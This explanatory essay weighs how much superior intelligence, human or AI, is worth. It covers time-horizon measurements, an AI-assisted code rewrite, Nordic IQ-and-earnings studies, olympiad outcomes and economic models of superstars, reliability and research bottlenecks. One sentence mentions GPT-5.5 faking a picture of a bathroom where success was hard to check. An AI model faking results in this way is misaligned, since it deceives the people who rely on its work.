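The trend is more certain than the length of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to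 30 is much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

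### A $120,000 rewrite

The savings are easiest to see in software. In 2026 GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review throughout.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in AI use, a figure that leaves out salaries. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, 14.5 weeks of one engineer's time brings the total to about $190,000, and colleagues' reviews add more. Suppose a team of five would have needed a year to do the same job by hand, at a cost of $1.25 million. Even if the reviews doubled the AI-assisted cost, it would be less than a third of the cost by hand.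 A rewrite is an unusually favourable case, though, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among other companies that are rewriting large programs, which software companies had long regarded as a classic mistake. The AI work to rewrite the programming tool Bun would have cost an estimated $165,000 at normal prices, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's own coding product started 10% faster on Linux with the new version of Bun, and hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

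Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite the size of GitHub's wasn't affordable before AI agents. Like the extra invoice checks in the earlier example, it is work that nobody would have bought at the old price. If GitHub was right to forgo the rewrite at that price and right to go ahead with it using AI, the project is worth more to the company than the roughly $190,000 it cost, plus reviews, and less than the million dollars or more that a human team might have cost.

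## Do more intelligent minds achieve proportionally more?

Hosu's essay cites the modest careers of most people with very high IQ scores as a reason to doubt that a machine of superior intelligence would achieve much. Better evidence comes from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which tested most young men for military service. Researchers can match those scores with the men's earnings decades later.

### Sweden's top earners

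*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages and cognitive test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men, who had taken the test at 18 or 19. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, which is higher than about five men in six. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the average for the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023).

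Luck can produce this pattern even when ability helps everyone. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled competitors do well, but they are rare, and the luckiest of the many moderately skilled competitors outnumber them at the top. Pay can also rise without any change in ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* finds that the pay advantage of Swedish finance workers grew sharply while their measured talent did not improve.

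The Swedish averages show how able people are at each wage. The return to ability is the extra wage that comes with extra ability, which can look very different even in the same data. The averages therefore don't establish that ability beyond an IQ of 115 earns nothing.

### Average ability and average pay

A hypothetical town has 900 workers of ordinary ability, who all score 100 on a test, and 100 able workers, who all score 130. The town has three kinds of job.

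| | Earning €30,000 | Earning €60,000 | Earning €120,000 | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 810 | 72 | 18 | €34,200 |
| Able workers | 40 | 48 | 12 | €55,200 |
| Average score | 101 | 112 | 112 | |

The bottom row shows a plateau like Sweden's, since workers earning €120,000 are no more able on average than those earning €60,000. But in the right-hand column, able workers earn 61% more than ordinary ones and are six times as likely to have a top job. Ordinary workers still hold 18 of the 30 top jobs because there are nine times as many of them. Only the right-hand column measures the return to ability, and even that would be misleading if the able workers also had richer parents or better schools.

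Swedish data show no plateau in earnings as cognitive ability rises. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes an analysis in which earnings rose most steeply among the lowest scorers and at a similar rate in all the higher groups. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) covers about 1.18 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. Men who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 20% more from work. Among men with income from savings and investments, the same difference in ability was associated with about 75% more such income, based on the estimated coefficient, though the paper's text gives 60%. Comparing brothers, which removes the effect of a shared family background, reduces the advantage in earnings from work to about 15%.

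Individual earnings vary widely around these averages. Ability and year of birth together account for only about 5% of the variation in the men's log earnings. If each standard deviation of ability adds 20%, a man three standard deviations above the mean, who outscores all but about one man in 740, would earn 73% more than a man of average ability. The Swedish data are too coarse to test this, because the overall score has only nine grades and the highest is meant to cover the top 4%, so a good engineer and the best mathematician in the country would probably get the same grade.

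It is harder to say whether the gain is *proportional* to intelligence, because IQ has no natural unit. Test makers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not 40% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The choice of scale also affects whether a graph of achievement against intelligence looks straight or curved. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st takes 0.025 standard deviations, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes 0.27, about eleven times as much.

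### Finland and Norway

In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) studied Finnish men's average earnings at each level of ability and their average ability at each level of earnings, and found that both curves steepen near the top. The strictest sample contains 336,000 men with earnings for every year from age 35 to 45. Average ability is roughly flat across the lowest 40% of earners, then rises at an increasing rate. Among all the men tested, the average score was at the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1% of earners.

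The return to ability is how much earnings rise with ability. A man's average rank in earnings rises almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster after that. The upturn is easier to see when earnings are measured in euros instead of ranks. Terviö's main ability score gives most weight to the parts of the test that best predict earnings, which could make the relationship look stronger than it is, but each of the three parts shows the same overall shape separately. The Finnish records also replace every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which hides the very highest pay and may make the curve look flatter than it is.

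Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. Top earners there may take more of their income as capital gains, or may have tried less hard on the test. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) later added a third country. It examined over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway and found almost the same pattern in both, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. The curve was again steepest at the top, whether scores were plotted against earnings or earnings against scores, so Sweden looks like the exception.

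### The far tail

Conscription tests contain few questions hard enough to separate the top 1% from the top 0.01%, the range that matters most for guessing what a superhuman machine might do. Some researchers hold that the benefits of ability stop at an IQ of around 120, one of several possibilities that Gladstone and Barrett (2023) set out in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested this idea on 48,558 people in four American and British studies and found no such threshold. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1% of the variation on average. But a sample of that size would include only about five people from the top 1 in 10,000.

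The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from the psychologist Lewis Terman, who in 1921 began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of 135 or more. As a group they did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom Terman tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won the physics prize. Terman's colleague Melita Oden compared the 100 most successful men in the group with the 100 least successful and found that their childhood IQs differed by only a few points.

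The missing Nobel Prizes are weak evidence because the prize is rare. Suppose one American in a million of that generation won a science Nobel, and Terman's children were a hundred times more likely to win than average. The expected number of winners among 1,500 children would be 0.15, so the most likely result is none. Oden's comparison is stronger evidence. Within a group that is already very able, small differences in a childhood score evidently matter less than other things, such as drive.

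The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971, gave the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, to children of 12 or 13. The test was hard enough at that age that even very able children seldom reached the maximum score. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of them, all from the top 1%, for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher childhood scores in mathematics were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 children from the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% held doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans.

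Mathematical olympiads provide evidence from further up the range of ability. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations in later life. A difference of 11 points, one standard deviation in this group, is therefore associated with about a third more papers and 60% more citations. It is also associated with an 11-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, compared with an average of 22%. These are large effects among teenagers who are already among the best in their countries, though the scores reflect practice and enthusiasm as well as ability.

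The differences are larger still for exceptional work. Olympiad gold medallists with doctorates in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as doctoral graduates of the ten leading departments. Only about nine people in the sample won one, so the multiple is uncertain. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a broader list of 126 scientific awards. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics won at least one between 2010 and 2023, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university.

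Prizes exaggerate differences in achievement, though. Committees award about the same number however good the candidates are, and a mathematician slightly better than the runner-up can win the whole prize, much as markets can pay a great deal for being slightly better. Papers and citations better reflect proportional differences, and the gains by those measures are substantial but far below fiftyfold.

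Circumstances matter a great deal even in this group, as they did for the migrants whose pay multiplied when they moved. Agarwal and Gaule found that competitors from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers than competitors from rich countries with the same score. They estimate that scoring 13 points lower has about the same effect.

### Scores as targets

In *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, Hosu objects that test scores lose their meaning both at the extremes and when people treat them as targets. Near the top, where almost everyone answers almost every question correctly, one careless slip can separate the best from the second best, and too few people score that high to check what the difference means. The olympiad results suggest that harder questions help, since Agarwal and Gaule found that points on the most difficult problems predicted later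 achievement better than points on the easier ones.

The second part is more serious for AI. Among people, someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be good at arithmetic and spatial puzzles, so a short test helps predict many other abilities. But a developer can raise an AI system's score by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, without improving anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that the ability of AI systems doesn't lie on a single scale, so an excellent IQ test result doesn't justify assuming broad ability. It adds that an obvious blunder doesn't rule out outstanding general intelligence. A machine that earned an olympiad gold medal would not necessarily have a one in 56 chance of winning a major scientific prize. It might have a much better chance or none, depending on whether it could also choose good problems and pursue them for years.

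Developers do not need an intelligence score to aim at, because they can train for the results they want. They can reward a system for writing programs that run faster and still pass their tests, or for mathematical proofs that software has checked. A drug company doesn't care how a system would score on an IQ test if it keeps finding molecules that work. This largely answers Hosu's complaint that nobody can define superior intelligence well enough to build it, at least where success is easy to check. Where success is hard to check, results can mislead as badly as scores, as when GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom.

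### Chimpanzees and people

The gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees is far wider than any gap among people. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, while people have built cities and been to the Moon. A fourfold difference in brain size seems to go with an enormous difference in achievement.

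Yudkowsky thinks the ratio "tells us very little", because most of the difference probably lies in how the two brains work. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He uses the comparison more narrowly, to answer people who think each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. Evolving from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of humans, into modern people did not require a brain a hundred times as large, even with millions of years of improvements in how it worked.

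Yudkowsky also argues from energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra brain tissue added little thinking, natural selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. But our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient, so both extra tissue and extra thinking must have been useful. This shows that the returns were significant, but Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little about their size from it. The argument also measures success by surviving descendants, which is a poor guide to economic value. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann was one of the most productive scientists of the last century, but he had one child.

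The rival explanation is that people succeed mainly because they accumulate knowledge. No one could invent metalworking, writing and vaccines alone, but each generation can learn what the last one knew and add a little. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The timing supports it, since people have had brains of about the modern size for some 200,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. Experiments by Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), which gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half, also support it. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at most tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

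Culture can't fully explain why humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee raised in a human household still doesn't learn algebra. Some difference in individual brains had to come first. But that difference may have been modest, and most of the gain may have come later from the knowledge it allowed people to build up. If so, the step from ape to human was a threshold that can be crossed only once, and it gives no reason to expect a similar leap from another fourfold increase in anything.

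AI systems trained on human writing start past that threshold, with much of the accumulated knowledge already in them. If culture explains most of the gap, making such a system somewhat more intelligent might bring a gain closer to the difference between a silver and a gold medallist than to that between a chimpanzee and a person. Better accumulation could still produce a second leap, because a company can copy what one system learns to all the others. That would require systems that keep learning as they work, which GPT-5 could not do in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

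If the design of individual brains explains most of the gap, there may be a lot more to gain from better minds. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become harder just above the human level. He also points out that human heads may have stopped evolving to be larger partly because larger heads would not fit through the birth canal, a limit that does not apply to AI.

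## When does superior ability command a large return?

Olympiad contestants who scored clearly higher at school published about a third more mathematical papers later in life. Pay and fame at the top of a profession often differ by far more than a third, and economists have several explanations of how a modest advantage can earn so much. They devised most of these explanations for people, who can work in only one place at a time. The owner of a superior AI could run thousands of copies, which might raise its value to the world while lowering the price of each copy. The private premium is the extra money that a superior worker, or its owner, can charge. The social value is the net gain to everyone, including those who lose out.

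### Small differences in large companies

The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars gives two reasons why a few performers earn much more than rivals who are nearly as good. Several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent one, and technology lets the best performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. Suppose a lesson from one mathematics teacher is worth $1 more to each pupil than a lesson from another. In a classroom of 30, the difference is worth $30. If both teachers record the lesson and three million pupils each want to watch one of the recordings, the difference is worth $3 million, and the weaker teacher may sell nothing.

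A chief executive has no audience, but the job affects a whole company. The economists Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, published in 2008, assume that talent raises a firm's earnings by a percentage, so that

gain from a better executive = S × C × ΔT

where S is the value of the firm, ΔT is the difference in talent and C measures how strongly talent affects earnings. The same difference is worth ten times as much to a firm ten times as large, so the largest firms outbid the rest for the best executives.

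In their data for the early 2000s, the 250th-largest American firm was worth $25.0 billion, counting debt as well as shares, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid executives was $8.34 million. Pay rises roughly with the cube root of a firm's size. From this they work out what would happen if the 250th firm could have the best executive in the country for a year at no extra salary. Its value would rise by

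½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million ÷ $25.0 billion = 0.016%

or about $4.1 million. Yet the best executive earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th, or about $53 million. The 250th firm would be foolish to pay an extra $44 million for a gain of $4.1 million. A firm worth $500 billion would gain $81 million from the same difference in talent, so it can afford the salary.

The estimate infers talent from pay, which makes sense only if firms compete for executives and pay them what they are worth. Some economists think that executives partly set their own pay at the shareholders' expense. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive "steals" about 80% of their salary, which they find implausible. Pay and the value of large firms both rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as their theory predicts. The theory also fits later years fairly well.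 Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, and both then rose by about a fifth by 2011. But executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, which the basic theory cannot explain. Gabaix and Landier also think the true differences in talent are "surely greater" than 0.016%, because boards have only a rough idea of how good a candidate is.

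The best executive earns much of their pay because they can't run two firms at once. If someone could copy that executive, all 500 firms could employ a copy. Applying the same formula to every firm gives a total gain of about $2.3 billion for a year's work, while the 500 executives earn about $4.9 billion in total. Shareholders would therefore gain more from saving on salaries than from better decisions. But the salary savings would mostly move money from executives to shareholders, and only the $2.3 billion is clearly a social gain.

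These figures compare people with one another, so they don't limit how much a machine better than any of them could add. A machine that raised the value of the 250th firm by 1% a year would add $250 million, or 30 times the pay of the firm's executive. How much of this the machine's owner could charge depends on the next-best machine. Suppose a rival system would add $240 million and each system costs $1 million a year to run. The rival's owner can cut its price to $1 million, which would leave the firm $239 million better off, so the owner of the better system can charge at most $11 million. If another company matches the better system, the price falls towards $1 million and the firm keeps nearly all the gain, so the owner's return can be far below the machine's social value.

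### Work that one mistake can ruin

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It exploded because of one kind, the O-ring seals, which failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production in which a mistake at any step can spoil the whole product. Without the term for machinery, his formula is

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

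where n is the number of steps, each q is the share of the product's value that survives one step on average, and B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake.

A product might be worth $10,000 if all ten steps in making it go right and nothing otherwise. If workers get each step right 90% of the time, all ten succeed 35% of the time, and the average product is worth about $3,500. At 99%, all ten succeed 90% of the time and the average is about $9,000, so workers who are 10% more reliable at each step produce about 2.6 times as much value.

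A reliable worker is also worth more among reliable colleagues. Replacing a 90% reliable worker with a 99% reliable one adds about $350 to the average product's value if the other nine workers are 90% reliable, but about $820 if they are 99% reliable. Firms with good staff therefore bid the most for good recruits. In Kremer's model, workers of similar skill end up in the same firms, and wages rise as steeply as output.

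All this depends on his assumption that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one at the same step. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers can replace a good one. If an excellent shelf-stacker does the work of two ordinary ones, a shop has no reason to pay them more than twice the ordinary wage.

AI systems increasingly carry out long chains of steps on their own. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the longest task that it completes with probability s has about

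H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

steps, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show. For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays constant and that the system never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even the best of the openly available models in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. These models were more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier ones, while models that reasoned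 before answering were not. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

Extra copies can make up for lower reliability if something detects the failures. With a perfect check after each step, two independent attempts by a system that is 90% reliable succeed 99% of the time, which matches one attempt by a superior system that is 99% reliable. But copies share weaknesses. If half of the failures occur on steps that every copy gets wrong, more attempts cannot raise reliability above 95% per step, or about 60% over ten steps. Sinha and colleagues also found that combining several outputs from a smaller model did not match the gains from using a larger one.

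A more reliable system therefore keeps its advantage when it is copied, and the advantage may even grow. A firm can use the same 99% reliable system at all ten steps, but might struggle to recruit ten people that good. If competitors can buy the system too, most of the gain should reach customers through lower prices.

Reliability also affects how much human checking a chain of steps needs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check each step, or twenty to check only the finished report, and the system repeats whatever fails. At 80% reliability per step, checking every step takes 37.5 minutes on average and checking only the report takes 39. At 95%, the times are 32 and 23 minutes. A firm would switch to a single check somewhere in between, and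 further improvements would then save more time than before. In the researchers' data on occupations, AI tends to carry out consecutive steps, which fits this account, although they used a language model to put each occupation's steps in order.

Until AI does all ten steps, the people who do the remaining ones may become more valuable. If AI does nine at 99%, raising the last worker from 90% to 99% is worth the $820 calculated above instead of $350. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can then spend all their time on the remaining steps. Labour income can therefore rise when AI takes over part of the work.

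### Questions beyond ordinary ability

Some problems are too hard for any number of ordinary workers to solve. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model this by arranging questions along a line. People know the answer to one question, in the middle. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, and uncertainty about a question's answer grows with its distance, d, from the known one.

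A routine worker makes a guess from what people already know, as a junior doctor does in applying a standard diagnosis. A genius works out the exact answer, as a specialist might with an unusual case, but the effort rises with distance. The value of their answers is

routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

genius: 1 − ηd²

where q is the distance at which a guess becomes too unreliable to act on, and η measures how quickly new knowledge gets more costly to produce. With q = 0.25 and η = 2, the values are as follows.

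| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | Genius | Advantage of the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.195 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.955 | 0.555 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The advantage peaks at a distance of 0.25, where the value a routine worker produces reaches zero. Before that point, each extra 0.01 of distance reduces the routine worker's value by 0.04 and the genius's by no more than 0.01, so the gap widens. Beyond it, the routine worker's value stays at zero while the genius's keeps falling. The peak stays at this point as long as η is no more than 1/(2q²), a limit of 8 here. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore give them the questions just beyond what routine workers can answer and leave the hardest ones unanswered.

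Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which they assume are no better than human ones. Suppose η is 3 for the AI. A human genius is better than the AI by d², which is 0.0025 at a distance of 0.05 but 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. Human geniuses therefore move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they still give the best answers. But if AI is free to use, the most an employer gains from having a human genius falls from 0.875 to 0.25.

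Routine workers keep their jobs until managers reorganise the work. They then lose all their jobs if the AI's η is at most 1/q², which is 16 in this example, so even an AI eight times less efficient than a human genius would replace them. If the AI were less efficient still, with η = 20 for example, routine workers would keep only the questions between 0.2 and 0.25, the hardest they can answer.

This last result looks odd, and it probably depends on the assumption that using AI has no fixed cost. If an AI answer cost 0.1 more than a routine worker's, routine workers would still answer the easiest questions, those within about 0.025 of existing knowledge, because a guess there is nearly as good as the AI's answer. That seems more realistic.

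The social value rises even as the human premium shrinks. The average question yields 0.25 with routine workers alone and 0.75 with unlimited AI at η = 3, and more than half of the increase comes from questions that routine workers could not answer. The true gain could be larger, because in the model each new answer disappears after use, while a real discovery makes the questions around it easier. The model also leaves out superhuman AI. If η were lower for the AI than for people, the AI would give better answers than a human genius at every distance.

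### What stays scarce

*Genius on Demand* shows who should answer each question, but not who gets paid when AI is plentiful. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on that paper, the economist Garicano (2025) argues that this depends on what is still scarce. In his model, solving a problem is worth 1. If AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, there are three possible outcomes.

| | What one attempt's compute earns | What a problem's owner earns | What happens to workers |
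|---|---|---|---|
| More problems than AI can attempt | 0.8 | 0 | Everyone has work, because human effort saves compute |
| More compute than problems, and AI works alone | 0 | 0.8 | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| More compute than problems, but each needs a person | 0 | 0 | All income goes to workers, and their wages become more equal |

A problem's owner might be a hospital treating patients or a firm serving customers. Garicano uses radiology as an example of the last row. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI system was beating radiologists on some tests. In 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to liability and the variety of real cases, which keep a person involved in each case.

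The supply of problems can also grow. Someone has to specify each task, provide the data and check the result, and Garicano calls the cost of doing so the packaging cost. When this cost is below the value of the AI's work, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and the owners of compute earn the difference. If a solved problem is worth 1 and packaging costs 0.7, an AI that solves 80% of problems earns them 0.1 per problem and one that solves 90% earns them 0.2, so a modest improvement in ability doubles the return. If packaging costs 0.95, neither AI earns them anything.

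That doubled return may not go to whoever built the better AI. If several developers offer equally good systems, competition between them shifts the return to the owners of scarce chips. Garicano also assumes that the packaging cost is constant, which is doubtful. It might rise as firms run out of tasks that are easy to specify, or fall if AI learns to specify tasks and check results itself.

### Contests

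In a contest, the reward depends on being better than the others. Suppose news makes a share worth $51 while an investor's offer to sell a million shares at $50 is still open. The first trader to react makes $1 million at the seller's expense, and one a thousandth of a second slower makes nothing. Society gains only a share price that is accurate a moment sooner, which is worth very little. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can be highly profitable to whoever has it first even if it doesn't help the economy produce more.

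If twenty firms use copies of the same trading system, each has a one in twenty chance of being first and taking the $1 million gain from the seller. That chance is worth $50,000 on average. If each firm also spends $50,000 on faster connections and computers, their average profit is zero, and the whole gain has been spent on competing for it. If the shares go to the highest bidder instead of the fastest, equally able systems will bid the price up to almost $51, and the seller will get the gain. The premium disappears in both cases, but the race for speed also wastes resources.

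*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) documents such a race in real markets. It examines brief price gaps between a share-index contract traded in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. As traders spent heavily on speed, the typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Forecasting share prices is a similar contest. The first fund with a machine that could pick the best of a thousand stocks, as in Kokotajlo's example, would make a fortune. If every fund had one, they would all try to buy the same stock at once, and its price would jump before any could make much profit. Better forecasts could still have social value by directing money towards more productive companies.

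Research is also partly a contest, but the winner's reward can be larger or smaller than the social value of its superior ability. Suppose a new drug is worth $600 million a year to patients, and its patent is worth $1 billion to the laboratory that finds it first. If a rival would have found the drug a month later, the winner's superior ability benefits patients by only $50 million. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the benefit is $6 billion, six times the value of the patent.

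Lawsuits show why buyers may keep paying for superior ability after it stops giving them an advantage. In a $10 million dispute between two evenly matched sides, an AI advocate that raises one side's chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth $1 million to that side. Once the other side hires a copy, the odds return to even. Both sides keep paying because either would lose $1 million in expectation by dropping its advocate. Society gains only to the extent that better arguments on both sides improve the judge's decision.

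## How far do other inputs limit the value of more intelligence?

Outside contests, superior ability is also worth little when the other inputs it needs are missing. Hosu argues in *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* that Bronze Age smiths were intelligent enough to make steel but lacked the furnaces, ore and trade routes. Better bronze tools gradually led to better mines, ships and smelters, and eventually to steel, which made better tools again. If Max Planck had grown up among Stone Age hunter-gatherers, he might have become a clever hunter or shaman, but he could not have discovered quantum mechanics. An AI that designed a better battery or microscope today would face a similar wait, because factories would need thousands of hours to build the tools for better factories.

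Steel is a weaker example than it looks, because part of what Bronze Age smiths lacked was knowledge. Melting copper takes 1,085°C, so their furnaces were already nearly hot enough to smelt iron, whose ore turns into a spongy lump of metal at around 1,200°C without melting. A smith could then hammer the lump clean and harden it by heating it in charcoal. An exceptional smith might have discovered this process sooner. Cheap steel supports Hosu better, because it depended on equipment that took centuries to develop. Henry Bessemer's converter of 1856 turned several tons of iron into steel in about 20 minutes, but it needed blast furnaces and steam-driven blowers.

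### Amodei's list

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and physical limits such as the speed of light. Missing data and chaos restrict what any mind can know. The speed of the outside world is a more ordinary problem, since cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials take years. Scientists also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

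Suppose the drug team's project takes 100 weeks, of which the scientists spend 50 thinking and writing and 50 waiting for experiments. An AI that did that work a hundred times as fast would finish the project in 50.5 weeks, and an infinitely fast one would finish in 50. Neither could more than double the team's speed without shortening the experiments or running fewer of them.

Amodei nevertheless thinks that more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. By his estimate, biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and together these account for more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25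 years to develop it into a method of editing genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could work on them at once.

This is a good argument that a lack of insight slows biology, but tenfold looks optimistic. Part of the CRISPR delay occurred because biologists lacked data. They recognised the bacterial DNA as part of an immune system only after they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching stretches. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better laboratories. And a new technique still has to go through slow experiments and trials before it cures anyone.

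### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts numbers on this problem. He treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines do and some of which people do. Leaving out constants,

rate of progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is how much of each task gets done and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It plays the same role as ρ in the earlier formula for a firm's output. Jones takes θ to be negative, which makes the tasks complements, and the lower it is, the more the scarcest tasks hold back the rest.

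A laboratory divides a fixed budget between the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. Progress is then proportional to J^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1) and J is the average of c^b over all tasks, with c the cost of getting one unit of a task done. Each task's share of spending equals its share of J. Now suppose machines account for a share s of spending and become λ times as productive. Their costs fall by a factor of λ, so their part of J shrinks from s to s × λ^(−b), while the part for human tasks stays at 1 − s. Progress speeds up by a factor of

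(s × λ^(−b) + 1 − s)^(−1/b)

As λ grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves a ceiling of

(1 − s)^(−1/b)

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to people, so Jones sets s at 1/3. With θ = −1, b is ½ and the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Infinitely productive machines would free a third of the budget to spend on people, raising the amount of human work by a factor of 1.5. Progress would rise by another factor of 1.5 because abundant machine work can make up for some of the human work the laboratory lacks.

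Even a ceiling of 2.25 may be too high for AI, because Jones's "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators, and the money not spent on people also pays for buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

The ceiling rises when machines also take over tasks from people. The table applies Jones's formula to a field in which machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, again with θ = −1. Each figure is the factor by which progress speeds up.

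| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
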